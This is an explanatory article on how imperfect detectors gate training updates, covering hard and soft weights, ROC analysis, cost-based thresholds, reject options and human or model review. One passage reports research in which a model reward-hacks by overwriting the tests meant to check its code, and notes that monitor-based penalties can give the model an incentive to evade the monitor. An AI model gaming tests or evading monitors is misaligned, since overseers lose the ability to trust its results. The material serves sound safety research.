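# Thresholds and soft weights when an imperfect detector filters training signal

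## What does it mean for a detector to gate a training update?

Language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, get their abilities from training. A program runs a very large number of examples through the model and adjusts the model's numerical parameters a little after each batch. Some examples teach things the developer does not want, such as how to write a software exploit or cheat on a test. Nobody can read every example, so developers run an automatic detector over the data. The detector gives each example a score, and a rule called a *gate* turns that score into a weight on the example's effect. A *hard gate* keeps the full effect of examples that score below a threshold and removes the effect of those above it. A *soft gate* lowers the weight gradually as the score rises.

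Developers already filter the training of models that they release. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose parameters anyone can download, after removing material related to cyberattacks from its training. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, the released model solved 81% of the tasks on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, while a version trained without this filtering solved 90.5%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%. The filtering therefore removed some hacking skill but left most of it. We cannot tell from these figures whether the remaining skill came from attack material that the filter missed or from ordinary programming text that no filter would have removed.

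### How one example changes a model

A language model assigns probabilities to the next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The *loss* on an example measures how badly the model predicted it. For each token, one takes the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and then minus the natural logarithm of that probability. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30. The *gradient* of the loss, g, is a list with one number per parameter, each giving how fast the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly. Training moves the parameters the other way. For a batch of B examples, the ordinary update to the parameters θ is

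θ ← θ − (η/B) · (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_B)

where η, the learning rate, is a small number that sets the size of the step. A gate puts a weight in front of each gradient:

θ ← θ − (η/B) · (w(s₁)·g₁ + w(s₂)·g₂ + … + w(s_B)·g_B)

Here s is the detector's score for an example, and w(s), the example's weight, is a number between 0 and 1. If every weight is 1, this is ordinary training.

A step also changes the loss on texts outside the batch. To a first approximation, an example changes the loss on another text by −(η/B)·w(s) times the dot product of their gradients. The dot product is large and positive when both texts pull the parameters in the same direction. Training on a malware example therefore makes other malware more probable but has little effect on the probability of cake recipes. In *Antibody*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) derive a more detailed version of this decomposition for fine-tuning,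 the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. They use it to argue that updates from benign examples mostly don't affect a model's refusals of harmful requests.

Because the weight is a multiplier, halving it halves the example's effect on that step. The effect over a whole training run doesn't scale as simply, because the gradients change as the model does. Nguyen and colleagues warn that even small harmful gradients can accumulate over many updates and weaken a model's safety.

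### Where the gate sits

In pretraining, the long first phase of training on general text, the gated unit is usually a whole document. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered pretraining data to produce models that lack knowledge related to biological weapons. Documents with fewer than two terms from a blocklist went straight into the training set. A classifier assigned each of the rest a probability of unsafe content, and the pipeline excluded those above a set threshold. A stricter variant skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more blocklist terms, which came to 8.42% of the pretraining documents. This is still a hard gate on a score, with the keyword count as the score. Removing an example usually means training on something else in its place, and here the filtered models trained for slightly more than one pass over the remaining documents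 to match the unfiltered model's 550 billion tokens.

Whole documents are a coarse unit to filter, because a developer can lose a long and otherwise useful page over a few bad sentences. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, gate single tokens instead, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In one version, loss masking, they cancel the gradient from predicting a flagged token but leave the token in the text as context for later tokens. In the other, they also replace the token with a placeholder. Masking keeps the text coherent, though the model may still form some representation of the masked content. The placeholder prevents this but leaves gaps in the sentences. Giving text a weight of zero therefore stops the model from being trained to predict it, but the text can still serve as context.

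Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, apply the same masking to the steps of an agent's work. A weaker model learns to copy trajectories, which are recordings of a stronger model repairing software. The usual recipe keeps only the trajectories that end with the tests passing. In the dataset they used, that discards about 61% of the trajectories, although by their hand count at most 24% of the steps in failed trajectories were mistakes. They had another language model, the critic, label every step of the failed trajectories. Steps it labelled harmful (setting back the repair, for example by introducing a bug) got weight 0, and all others got weight 1. The masked steps stayed in the context so that the weaker model could learn to recover from an error without learning to make it.

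With no gate, training on 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed trajectories gave a student that solved 28.5% of SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection of real software problems. Training on the successful trajectories alone gave 30.9%. Adding the failed ones, but masking the steps that a critic marked as harmful, gave 32.2%, a gain of 1.3 points with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 2.3. The gate worked better than either keeping the failed trajectories whole or discarding them, even though the critic was weak. On 444 steps that Slinko and colleagues had labelled by hand, it caught only 28% of the harmful ones, and only 60% of the steps it marked as harmful actually were.

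When Slinko and colleagues used the same critic to also mask flagged steps in successful trajectories, the result fell to 29.4%. This is plausibly because successful trajectories contain fewer real mistakes, so more of the flags there are false alarms. Some of the drop may be noise, since two training runs that differ only in their random seed come out about one point apart. Slinko and colleagues did not try weights between 0 and 1.

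In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own training data. It makes several attempts at a task, a reward function scores them, and training raises the probability of the better attempts. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a small model on programming problems where it could get full reward by overwriting the tests meant to check its code. A monitor scored each attempt for this kind of cheating. In the arm they call *screening*, they excluded flagged attempts from the comparison with other attempts at the same problem and set those attempts' reward-driven term in the update to zero. Flagged attempts still contributed a regularising term, which keeps the model near its starting point.

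### Removing, shrinking, reversing

The gates so far give each update a weight of 0 or 1. Nguyen and colleagues shrink suspicious updates instead of removing them. They consider a company that fine-tunes its model on data from customers, some of whom may include harmful examples. The score compares the probabilities the model gives to the customer's answer and to a stock refusal. A model that has already learned to refuse will give the refusal a higher probability on a harmful request, so here a *low* score is suspicious. A softmax then turns the scores into weights. It divides each score by a constant called the temperature, exponentiates the result, and divides that by the sum of the exponentials in the batch. At a temperature of 1, an example that scores 2 below another in its batch gets about 14% of the other's weight.

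The weights in a batch add up to 1, so lowering one raises the others, and the same example can get a different weight in a different batch. In a test where 20% of the customer's data was harmful, weighting the examples this way cut the rate of harmful responses from 13.0% to 4.4% in a model that had already had protective training. It also lowered accuracy on the customer's task, school mathematics, from 16.0% to 13.8%.

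A gate cannot reverse an update, because that requires a negative coefficient, which is outside a gate's range. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning in language models, puts the common training methods into one formula in which a "gradient coefficient" multiplies each example's contribution. In supervised fine-tuning, the coefficient is always 1. Online rejection sampling reinforces all correct answers equally and gives wrong ones a coefficient of zero. GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that Wong and colleagues also use, allows negative coefficients, which make an answer less probable than before. GRPO did better than online rejection sampling on both mathematics benchmarks in that comparison. But *DeepSeekMath* cautions that all these methods fully trust the reward signal, and that even a carefully annotated dataset of mathematical reasoning had errors in about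 20% of its labels. If a good answer is mislabeled as wrong, a negative coefficient trains the model to avoid it.

In practice, the reversal comes from a *penalty* on the reward. Wong and colleagues subtract either a fixed amount from every attempt that scores above a threshold or an amount proportional to the monitor's score. How much this reverses the update depends on the other attempts at the same problem. In their programming task, passing the tests added 3.0 to the reward, compiling added 0.5, and the standard fixed penalty was 3.0. A cheat that the monitor caught therefore ended up with 0.5, the same as an honest attempt that compiled but failed the tests. Training pushes the model away from the cheat when other attempts did better, but if every attempt in the group gets the same penalty, the penalty cancels out. Screening and penalties also differ in how strong an incentive they give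 the model to evade the monitor, so choosing between them is a separate problem.

### One million examples

A single numerical case makes it possible to compare such choices. Suppose a developer has 1,000,000 training examples, of which 2% are harmful. That 2% is the *base rate*. The scores of benign examples follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scores of harmful examples follow a normal distribution with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. The two overlap, so no threshold separates them cleanly. The developer installs a hard gate at a score of 1.645, which gives these expected counts:

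| | Passes the gate | Flagged and removed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 7,226 | 12,774 | 20,000 |
| Benign | 931,000 | 49,000 | 980,000 |
| All | 938,226 | 61,774 | 1,000,000 |

The *true positive rate* (TPR), or recall, is the share of harmful examples that the detector flags, here 64%. The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of benign examples that it flags, here 5%. Lowering the threshold raises both, and Flach (2016) treats the relation between them as the basic description of a detector in *ROC Analysis*. The 7,226 harmful examples that pass are the *leak*, and the 49,000 benign examples that the gate removes are the *benign loss*. Gating reduces the harmful share of the data from 2% to about 0.8%.

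*Precision* is the share of flagged examples that really are harmful. Here it is 12,774 out of 61,774, or 21%, so about four in five of the removed examples were benign. Precision is this low mostly because the base rate is low, not because the detector is bad. One of the judges that Wong and colleagues tested, the language model Qwen3 235B, caught 67% of the cheating attempts on a benchmark at an FPR of 3.5%, which is somewhat better than the detector in the example. Its published accuracy implies that about 37% of the benchmark's responses were cheating attempts, and at that base rate about 92% of its flags were right. With the same error rates on data with a base rate of 2%, its precision would be 28%.

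When a gate reweights flagged examples instead of removing them, one can count weight instead of examples. If the developer halves the flagged updates, the leak is the 7,226 missed examples plus half of the 12,774 flagged ones, for a total harmful weight of 13,613, and the benign weight lost drops to 24,500. If the developer gives flagged examples a coefficient of −1, the total harmful weight is −5,548, and the total benign weight falls from 980,000 to 882,000 because each false alarm loses its own contribution and cancels that of another benign example. These sums assume that all gradients have the same size and direction. Real gradients differ, so the sums describe what a gate lets through but only roughly what the model learns.

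Precision averages over everything above the threshold. The *posterior* is the probability that an example with one particular score is harmful, given the base rate. About 800 harmful and 5,300 benign examples score between 1.95 and 2.05, so an example with a score of 2 has a posterior of about 13%. In general, if π is the base rate and h(s) and b(s) are the heights of the harmful and benign curves at score s,

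posterior = π·h(s) / (π·h(s) + (1 − π)·b(s))

At the threshold of 1.645 the posterior is only 7%, and it reaches 50% only at a score of about 2.95. Most of the examples this gate removes are therefore individually more likely to be benign than harmful. The posterior also depends on the base rate. With 20% harmful data, as in the customer data of Nguyen and colleagues, a score of 2 would give a posterior of 65%.

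Many detectors output a probability rather than a bare score. A detector is *calibrated* if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 13% of the examples to which it assigns 13% are harmful. Existing detectors are often poorly calibrated. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) examined guard models, which are language models that classify requests and responses as safe or unsafe, and found them overconfident. Several had a stated confidence between 90% and 100% for most predictions. Even for two of the better ones, confidence and accuracy differed by more than 10 percentage points on average, and the gap varied considerably between datasets. A hard gate can still work if harmful examples tend to score higher than benign ones, because the developer can adjust the threshold until the error rates are acceptable. A soft gate that uses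 the stated probability without correcting it carries the error into every weight it sets.

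## What does the ROC curve say about where to set the threshold?

Nothing so far justifies the threshold of 1.645 in the running example. The developer could have put it anywhere, and each position gives a different leak and a different benign loss. The *ROC curve* plots all the options together, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical one. Each possible threshold is one point on the curve. (The letters stand for "receiver operating characteristic", a name from signal detection theory.)

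### Drawing the curve

At a very high threshold the gate flags nothing, and the curve starts in the bottom left corner. At a very low one it flags everything, and the curve ends in the top right corner. Three points along the way, for the million examples of which 2% are harmful:

| Threshold | FPR | TPR | Leak | Benign loss | Harmful share of what passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.326 | 1% | 37% | 12,558 | 9,800 | 1.3% |
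| 1.645 | 5% | 64% | 7,226 | 49,000 | 0.8% |
| 1.000 | 16% | 84% | 3,173 | 155,482 | 0.4% |

At the first threshold, the gate loses 1.3 benign examples for every harmful one it catches. Moving from the first threshold to the second catches another 5,332 harmful examples and loses 7.4 benign ones for each. Moving to the third catches 4,053 more and loses 26 benign ones for each. The ratio rises because the remaining harmful examples have scores that are more and more common among benign ones.

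The slope of the ROC curve is the gain in TPR per unit of added FPR. Lowering the threshold slightly past a score s raises the TPR in proportion to h(s) and the FPR in proportion to b(s), the heights of the harmful and benign score curves at s. The slope there is therefore h(s)/b(s), the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times as probable the score is for a harmful example as for a benign one. In the running example it equals e^(2s − 2), which is 14.2 at the first threshold, 3.6 at the second and exactly 1 at the third. The base rate doesn't affect the curve, because the TPR is calculated only from harmful examples and the FPR only from benign ones.

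A real detector's ROC curve is drawn from a finite set of labelled examples, so it has steps, and the rates at a given threshold have to be counted from those examples. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a paper on guardrails that compare texts for similarity, describes published code that instead interpolated between neighbouring thresholds. For one simple classifier, the code gave an FPR of 50% at a threshold of 0.5. Direct counting gave 23 false alarms in 1,500 benign cases, or 1.5%.

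### Why the area under the curve does not help

People often summarize the curve by the area under it (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful example scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. In the running example, the harmful score minus the benign score follows a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation √2, so the AUC is about 0.92. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector would give 1.

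That calculation doesn't depend on a particular threshold, so the AUC can't be used to choose one. A detector can have a respectable AUC and be nearly useless at its default threshold. *REALIS* (2026), which presents a dataset for testing detectors of AI-generated images, reports an AUC of 0.81 for a detector called LASTED on one part of the data. LASTED scored almost every image there, real or generated, below 0.5, so the default threshold of 0.5 caught only 12% of the generated images, and a lower one would have caught more.

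The AUC also depends very little on the low-FPR part of the curve, which matters most for filtering. In the running example, the region with an FPR below 5% makes up less than 3% of the area. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) deals with this by putting the FPR on a logarithmic scale and measuring the area only between 0.1% and 10%. That seems a better way to compare detectors for a filter, but it doesn't determine where to set the threshold.

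A deeper objection to the AUC is that it can weigh leaks against false alarms differently for two detectors tested on the same data. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that, for calibrated scores, the AUC reflects an average loss from errors over many thresholds, and the detector's own scores determine how much each threshold counts. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) likens this to choosing a measuring instrument according to the object being measured.

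### The best rule for a fixed benign loss

Suppose the developer is willing to lose 5% of the benign examples and wants to remove as much harm as possible within that limit. The gate could flag any set of scores, such as those between 1 and 3, and not only those above a threshold. Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, found the best rule for testing one hypothesis against another. Here the hypotheses are that an example is benign and that it is harmful. Their result, the Neyman-Pearson lemma, is that the best rule flags every example whose likelihood ratio exceeds some constant λ. The developer lowers λ until the rule flags 5% of the benign examples.

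The proof is short. Call this rule R, and let Q be any other rule that removes no more benign examples than R does. Scores that both rules flag contribute equally to both, so only the scores that one rule flags and the other does not can make a difference. Q removes no more benign examples than R in total, so it also removes no more of them in the part that it flags alone. In the part that R flags alone, every score has h(s) greater than λ·b(s). In the part that Q flags alone, h(s) is at most λ·b(s). Therefore

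harmful share in R alone ≥ λ · benign share in R alone ≥ λ · benign share in Q alone ≥ harmful share in Q alone

and R catches at least as much harm as Q. The base rate appears nowhere in this argument, so a developer who doesn't know how much of the data is harmful can still use the lemma.

A threshold can catch many more harmful examples than a badly ordered rule with the same benign loss. The gate at 1.645 loses 49,000 benign examples and catches 64% of the harmful ones. If it spared the scores above 2.326, where 1% of the benign examples lie, and instead flagged the scores just below 1.645 that hold another 1%, it would still lose 49,000 benign examples but catch only 30% of the harmful ones.

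In the running example, the likelihood ratio always rises with the score, so a threshold on the score is the best possible rule. This may not hold for a real detector, which might, for example, give its highest scores to news reports about malware. A threshold on the score would then remove those reports before it removed actual malware.

A second limitation, which Neyman and Pearson pointed out themselves, is that their argument treats every wrongly rejected sample as equally bad. They add in a footnote that other ideas of relative value may come in if one means to use the accepted samples and discard the rejected ones. A training filter does exactly this, and losing the only clear explanation of a topic is worse than losing the tenth copy of a press release. If the developer can estimate each example's value, the proof still works with value in place of counts. The lemma then favours keeping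 examples at scores where the benign ones are especially valuable.

### Dents in the curve

If the likelihood ratio always falls as the score falls, the ROC curve gets steadily flatter from left to right. Otherwise, it has a dent. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports the recall of a real safety guard whose curve has such a dent, measured on 105 requests that a model had answered. The guard caught none of them at an FPR of 0.1%, 8% at 0.5%, 24% at 1%, 45% at 2%, 62% at 5%, and 68% at 10%. Its recall is close to the running example in the middle of this range but much worse at very low FPRs, because its highest scores went to harmless requests.

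Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, show how to do better than the curve where it has a dent. The *convex hull* is the line a string would make if stretched tightly over the top of the curve, touching some points and running straight between them. A developer can reach any point on a straight stretch by choosing at random between the thresholds at its two ends. For the guard, the hull runs straight from the bottom left corner to the point with an FPR of 1% and a recall of 24%. A developer who set that threshold and removed each flagged example with probability one half would get an FPR of 0.5% and a recall of 12%, compared with 8% for a plain threshold at the same FPR. On 105 requests this is a difference of about four, which could be chance.

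Randomising is also useful when a score takes only a few values. O'Brien and colleagues count blocklist terms, so moving the cut-off by one term can change the benign loss by a lot. Choosing at random between two neighbouring cut-offs can reach the settings in between. With several detectors, Provost and Fawcett draw one hull over all the ROC curves and discard any detector whose curve never touches it.

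Where the curve has no dent, randomising between two thresholds catches fewer harmful examples than a single threshold with the same FPR. In the running example, mixing the thresholds of 2.326 and 1.000 to reach an FPR of 5% would catch about 50% of the harmful examples, while the single threshold of 1.645 catches 64%.

### Putting a price on each error

The lemma gives the best rule once someone has fixed the benign loss, but it doesn't say how much loss to accept. Neyman and Pearson compared this to asking whether it is worse to convict an innocent person or to acquit a guilty one, and wrote that the balance "must be left to the investigator". To strike it, the developer needs a price for each error. Let c_leak be the cost of one harmful example that passes the gate and c_loss the cost of one benign example that the gate removes, with π as the base rate. Provost and Fawcett write the expected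 cost per example as

π · (1 − TPR) · c_leak + (1 − π) · FPR · c_loss

Now lower the threshold slightly, past a score s. The gate catches extra harmful examples in proportion to π·h(s) and saves c_leak on each. It also removes extra benign examples in proportion to (1 − π)·b(s) and pays c_loss for each. The move is worth making as long as the saving exceeds the payment, which means that the gate should flag a score when

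h(s)/b(s) > ((1 − π) · c_loss) / (π · c_leak)

The right-hand side is a slope on the ROC plot. All points with the same expected cost lie on a straight line with that slope, and lines further up and to the left have lower expected cost. The best threshold is at the point where the lowest-cost line that still reaches the curve touches it.

Equivalently, the rule flags an example when its posterior probability of being harmful exceeds c_loss/(c_loss + c_leak). Flores and colleagues give the same result for calibrated scores, where the best probability threshold is the relative cost of a false alarm. This version is easier to remember, but it relies on the detector's probabilities being right.

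With a base rate of 2%, benign examples outnumber harmful ones 49 to 1, so the required likelihood ratio is 49 divided by the maximum number of benign examples we would give up to stop one harmful example from getting through.

If a leak is as bad as losing a benign example, the gate should flag only scores above about 2.95, where the posterior reaches 50%. It then catches 17% of the harmful examples and loses about 1,600 benign ones. Leaks and lost benign examples together fall only from 20,000 with no gate to about 18,100. With the original gate at 1.645, they would total 56,226, nearly three times as many as with no gate. The original gate is better than no gate only when a leak is more than 3.8 times as bad as losing a benign example.

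If a leak counts 10 times as much as a discarded benign example, the threshold falls to about 1.80 and the required posterior to 9%. The gate then catches 58% of the harmful examples and discards about 35,600 benign ones, for a total loss of about 119,400, compared with 200,000 with no gate. The gate at 1.645 does almost as well, with a total loss of 121,260.

If a leak is 49 times as bad as losing a benign example, the required likelihood ratio is 1 and the threshold is 1.00. The required posterior is 2%, the same as the base rate, so the gate removes any example whose score makes it more likely than average to be harmful. It catches 84% of the harmful examples and loses 16% of the benign ones.

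The same calculation works for the safety guard if we assume it would perform equally well on training data with 2% harmful examples. If missing a harmful example is as bad as removing a benign one, the developer should turn the guard off, because the required slope is 49 and the steepest line from the origin to any of its reported points has a slope of 24. At an FPR of 1%, it would remove 4,800 harmful examples and 9,800 benign ones. If missing a harmful example is 10 times as bad, the required slope falls to 4.9. Raising the FPR from 2% to 5% is then worthwhile, since it adds 17 points of recall, a slope of 5.7. Raising it further to 10% adds only 6 points, a slope of 1.2, so 5% is the best of the reported settings.

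Developers will rarely know exactly how many times as harmful a leak is as a false alarm, but they may not need to. In the running example, suppose the developer assumes a ratio of 10 and sets the threshold at 1.80. If the true ratio is 5 or 20, the total harm from both kinds of error is only about 8% higher than at the best threshold for that ratio. But treating the two errors as equally harmful when a leak is really 49 times as harmful would be a serious mistake. The formula also assumes that the thousandth leaked example does as much harm as the first, and the only way to check that is to train models on data filtered at different thresholds.

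### What common shortcuts assume

Many people set thresholds without naming any price. But a threshold that someone picks for another reason is still the best one for some price, and working the rule backwards gives that price. In the running example it is 49 divided by the likelihood ratio at the threshold:

| Rule | Threshold | FPR | TPR | Implied price of a leak, in benign examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
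| Maximise accuracy | 2.95 | 0.2% | 17% | 1 |
| Fix the FPR at 1% | 2.33 | 1% | 37% | 3.5 |
| Maximise F1 | 2.25 | 1.2% | 40% | 4 |
| Fix the FPR at 5% | 1.645 | 5% | 64% | 13.5 |
| Fix the FPR at 10% | 1.28 | 10% | 76% | 28 |
| Maximise Youden's index | 1.00 | 16% | 84% | 49 |

Accuracy, the share of all examples that the detector gets right, counts every error equally. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 machine learning conferences and found that accuracy was the most common metric for two-class problems at two of them. It is a strange choice for rare harms, because a gate that flags nothing in the running example is 98% accurate, while the gate at 1.645 is only 94% accurate.

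Youden's index is the TPR minus the FPR. *Index for rating diagnostic tests* (Youden, 1950) proposed it as an objective way to rate medical tests and to decide whether two tests really differ. Later researchers also used it to choose a test's threshold, taking the one that gives the highest index. The ROC curve has a slope of 1 at that threshold, because beyond it the FPR rises faster than the TPR.

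Youden wrote that the index assumes false positives to be "as undesirable as false negatives". This is true of the rates, but not of individual examples. In the running example, one point of TPR is 200 harmful examples and one point of FPR is 9,800 benign ones, so weighting the points equally means treating one missed harmful example as equivalent to 49 benign examples removed. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, proves that, in general, the index implies a cost ratio of (1 − π) to π for a false negative relative to a false positive, where π is the base rate. The index weights the two errors equally only when half the cases are positive, and the implied ratio changes with the base rate even if the harm from each error stays the same.

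Smits sees a use for the index when a disease is rare and a positive result only sends someone to a doctor, because a false alarm then does little harm and it makes sense to weight missed cases heavily. A pipeline that sends flagged documents to a human reviewer is similar, but a hard gate is not, because its flag is the final decision. Youden seems to have known that the two errors do different kinds of harm. According to *From blue November to broader diagnosis*, he noted that a missed case matters most when delay affects the course of the disease, and that false alarms can divert resources from people who are actually ill.

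F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, or 2 × (harmful examples caught) divided by (all harmful examples + all flagged examples). Its highest value in the running example is about 0.40. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves that the threshold with the best F1 is where the posterior equals half of that best F1, which here is about 20%. Using this threshold implies that leaking one harmful example is as bad as discarding 4 benign ones. In general this ratio is 2/F1 − 1, where F1 is the best value, so it depends on the detector's quality. If a better detector raised the mean score of harmful examples from 2 to 3, the best F1 would rise to about 0.70 and the implied ratio would fall to 1.9, even though a leaked example would do just as much harm as before.

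Maximising F1 has worse consequences when the detector is bad. Lipton and colleagues show that if a detector gives every example the same score, flagging everything maximises expected F1. A filter that did this would delete the whole dataset because the detector's scores carry no information. They also show that the best decision about one example can depend on the others in its batch. Maximising expected F1 means flagging an example with a 10% probability of being positive if it is the most suspicious in its batch, but not if it is in a large batch where all the others have a probability of 50%, since the threshold there is about 33%. F1 also ignores benign examples that the detector correctly accepts. In *REALIS*, the EFFORT detector came second on a version of F1 even though it flagged 59% of the real images.

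Fixing the FPR is more transparent, because the developer at least knows how much benign data the gate will remove. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026), which studies the detection of text that tries to hijack a language model's instructions, selects thresholds by the average of the F1 scores for the two classes. It also reports the TPR at FPRs of 1%, 5% and 10%, on the grounds that most real traffic is benign and blocking too much of it makes a safeguard unusable. A developer who really has a hard limit on benign loss faces the problem that the Neyman-Pearson lemma solves, and doesn't need to decide how to weigh missed detections against false positives.

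Often, though, 5% is just a convention, and then it errs in the opposite direction from F1. With the better detector, a gate with an FPR of 5% would still lose 49,000 benign examples, while leaks would fall from 7,226 to about 1,750. This choice would imply that a leak is 32 times as bad as losing a benign example, up from 13.5 times. A developer who kept the ratio at 13.5 would instead raise the threshold to 1.93. The better detector would then reduce both errors, losing about 26,000 benign examples and leaking about 2,850 harmful ones.

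## What should happen to examples the detector is unsure about?

With a threshold of 1.00 in the running example, an example that scores 1.01 loses its whole update and one that scores 0.99 keeps all of it, although both have a posterior of about 2%. Any single threshold separates nearly identical scores in this way. A detector could instead leave some cases undecided and pass them to a better judge. Research on classifiers with a *reject option* works out when this is worthwhile.

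### Chow's rule

The theory started with machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, considered characters that worn print or electrical noise had damaged, and let the machine refuse to name some of them. The rule that now carries Chow's name, usually credited to a second paper from 1970, gives a wrong answer a cost of 1, a right answer a cost of 0 and an abstention a cost of c. A classifier that answers will name the most probable class, and its expected cost is 1 minus that class's posterior. Abstaining is therefore cheaper when

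highest posterior < 1 − c

With two classes, this means abstaining when the posterior probability of harm lies between c and 1 − c. If c is one half or more, abstaining is never better than guessing, because the more likely class is right at least half the time.

In the running example, suppose for now that leaks and lost benign examples count equally. The best single threshold is then about 2.95 and makes about 18,100 errors. With c = 0.2, the classifier abstains on scores between about 2.25 and 3.64, where the posterior is between 20% and 80%. It sets aside about 18,750 examples, or 1.9% of the data, and errors fall to about 12,100.

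This is the *error-reject tradeoff*. In *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, Hellman and Raviv (1970) write both rates as functions of the posterior that the classifier requires before it answers. Raising that requirement increases abstentions and reduces errors, but additional abstentions avoid fewer and fewer errors. The first examples rejected have posteriors near 50%, so every two abstentions avoid about one error. At c = 0.2, the last examples rejected would have been wrong only one time in five. Hellman and Raviv also prove that the number of abstentions cannot exceed the original number of errors divided by c, because each abstention would have been an error with probability at least c. Here the limit is about 90,700, far above the actual number of abstentions.

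### A price, an error limit or a quota

The loss from an abstention is often unknown. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) compares three ways of stating the problem. The cost-based model assigns a penalty to each abstention, as in Chow's rule. The bounded-improvement model limits the average loss from errors on the examples the classifier decides, and maximises the number it decides. The bounded-abstention model fixes the share of examples the classifier must decide, and minimises the average loss from errors on them.

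They prove that all three models have a best strategy of the same form. An example's risk is the lowest expected loss of any decision on it. The strategy decides examples whose risk is below some constant α and abstains on those above it. The models differ only in how one finds α. In the running example, abstaining above a risk of 20% is the best strategy for an abstention penalty of 0.2, for an error limit of 1.24%, and for a requirement to decide 98.1% of the examples.

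The error limit and α are very different numbers here. A developer who wants an error rate of 1.24% can still decide examples that have nearly a 20% chance of error, because the great majority of examples are much safer and lower the average. Using the target as the cut-off would leave far too many examples undecided.

The three models differ at the boundary, where an example's risk is exactly α. If abstaining carries a penalty, both choices have the same expected loss and the classifier may do either. Under an error limit or a quota, it may have to choose at random, with a probability that meets the constraint exactly. This hardly matters for a continuous score, since almost no examples fall exactly on the boundary, but it matters when a language model rates documents from 0 to 10. If 80,000 documents share the boundary rating and the quota allows abstaining on 50,000 of them, the best strategy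 abstains on each with probability 5/8. Randomising served the same purpose in the Neyman-Pearson problem, which *Constrained Binary Decision Making* puts in one family with the two bounded reject models.

### Dropping an example is not abstaining

Chow's rule is not a reason to drop doubtful examples from training. When a character reader abstains, the character goes to someone who can read it, but nobody looks again at a document that a gate drops. The model trains without that document whether the gate dropped it out of doubt or because it looked harmful, so dropping the doubtful examples amounts to using a single threshold again.

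Chow's penalty for abstaining is also the same whatever the true class is, whereas dropping an example does harm only if the example was benign. Suppose leaking a harmful example is twice as bad as losing a benign one. The right cut-off is then to drop examples with a posterior probability of harm above 33%. Applying the full penalty for a benign loss to every dropped example would raise the cut-off to 50%.

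A real third option needs a judge that knows more than the detector, such as a human expert or a larger language model. O'Brien and colleagues use a simple two-stage filter of this kind, in which a blocklist passes suspicious documents to a classifier.

### Keep, drop or review

Let p be an example's posterior, c_h the penalty for a leak, c_b the penalty for losing a benign example, and r the cost of one review. Assume for now that the reviewer is always right.

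| Action | Cost if harmful | Cost if benign | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | c_h | 0 | p · c_h |
| Drop | 0 | c_b | (1 − p) · c_b |
| Review | r | r | r |

Review is cheaper than keeping when p is greater than r/c_h, and cheaper than dropping when p is less than 1 − r/c_b. The developer should therefore review when

r/c_h < p < 1 − r/c_b

and otherwise keep the examples below this band and drop those above it. With both error costs equal to 1, this is Chow's rule again.

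*Optimizing Abstaining Classifiers using ROC Analysis* (Pietraszek, 2005) derives the same rule from the ROC curve. The two ends of the band are the points where the curve has particular slopes, which depend on c_h, c_b, r and the base rate. The band exists only if r is less than c_h·c_b/(c_h + c_b). Otherwise, a single threshold is best.

Now take c_h = 49, c_b = 1 and r = 0.5, so that two reviews cost as much as one lost benign example. The band runs from a posterior of about 1% to one of 50%, or from a score of about 0.66 to 2.95:

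| | Keep (below 0.66) | Review (0.66 to 2.95) | Drop (above 2.95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1,800 | 14,760 | 3,440 |
| Benign | 730,000 | 248,400 | 1,580 |

The reviewer sees about 26% of all examples, and only about one in 18 of those is harmful. Compared with the best single threshold, adding review reduces the leak from 3,173 to about 1,800 and the benign loss from about 155,500 to about 1,600. The total penalty, including the reviews, falls from 311,000 to about 221,000. Reviews account for well over half of the new total.

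The limit on r, c_h·c_b/(c_h + c_b), stays below c_b no matter how large c_h becomes. Review is therefore never justified when it costs more than a benign example is worth, even if a leak would be very dangerous, because dropping the example already prevents the leak. This probably rules out human review for most ordinary web pages in a pretraining set, since one page among billions is worth very little. Human review makes more sense for data that are expensive to replace, such as demonstrations written by experts. For web text, the reviewer would have to be another model, and even that can be expensive. *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy* (2025), on processing large collections of text with language models, notes that scanning a few thousand-page documents once can cost hundreds of dollars.

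### Reviewers who make mistakes

Reviewers make mistakes, and Pietraszek's method can account for them because it lets the cost of review differ between the two classes. Suppose the reviewer misses 10% of harmful examples and wrongly rejects 2% of benign ones, regardless of score. Reviewing a harmful example then costs 0.5 plus 10% of 49, or 5.4, and reviewing a benign one costs 0.52. The review band shrinks to scores between about 0.73 and 1.74, and the share of examples in it falls from 26% to 19%.

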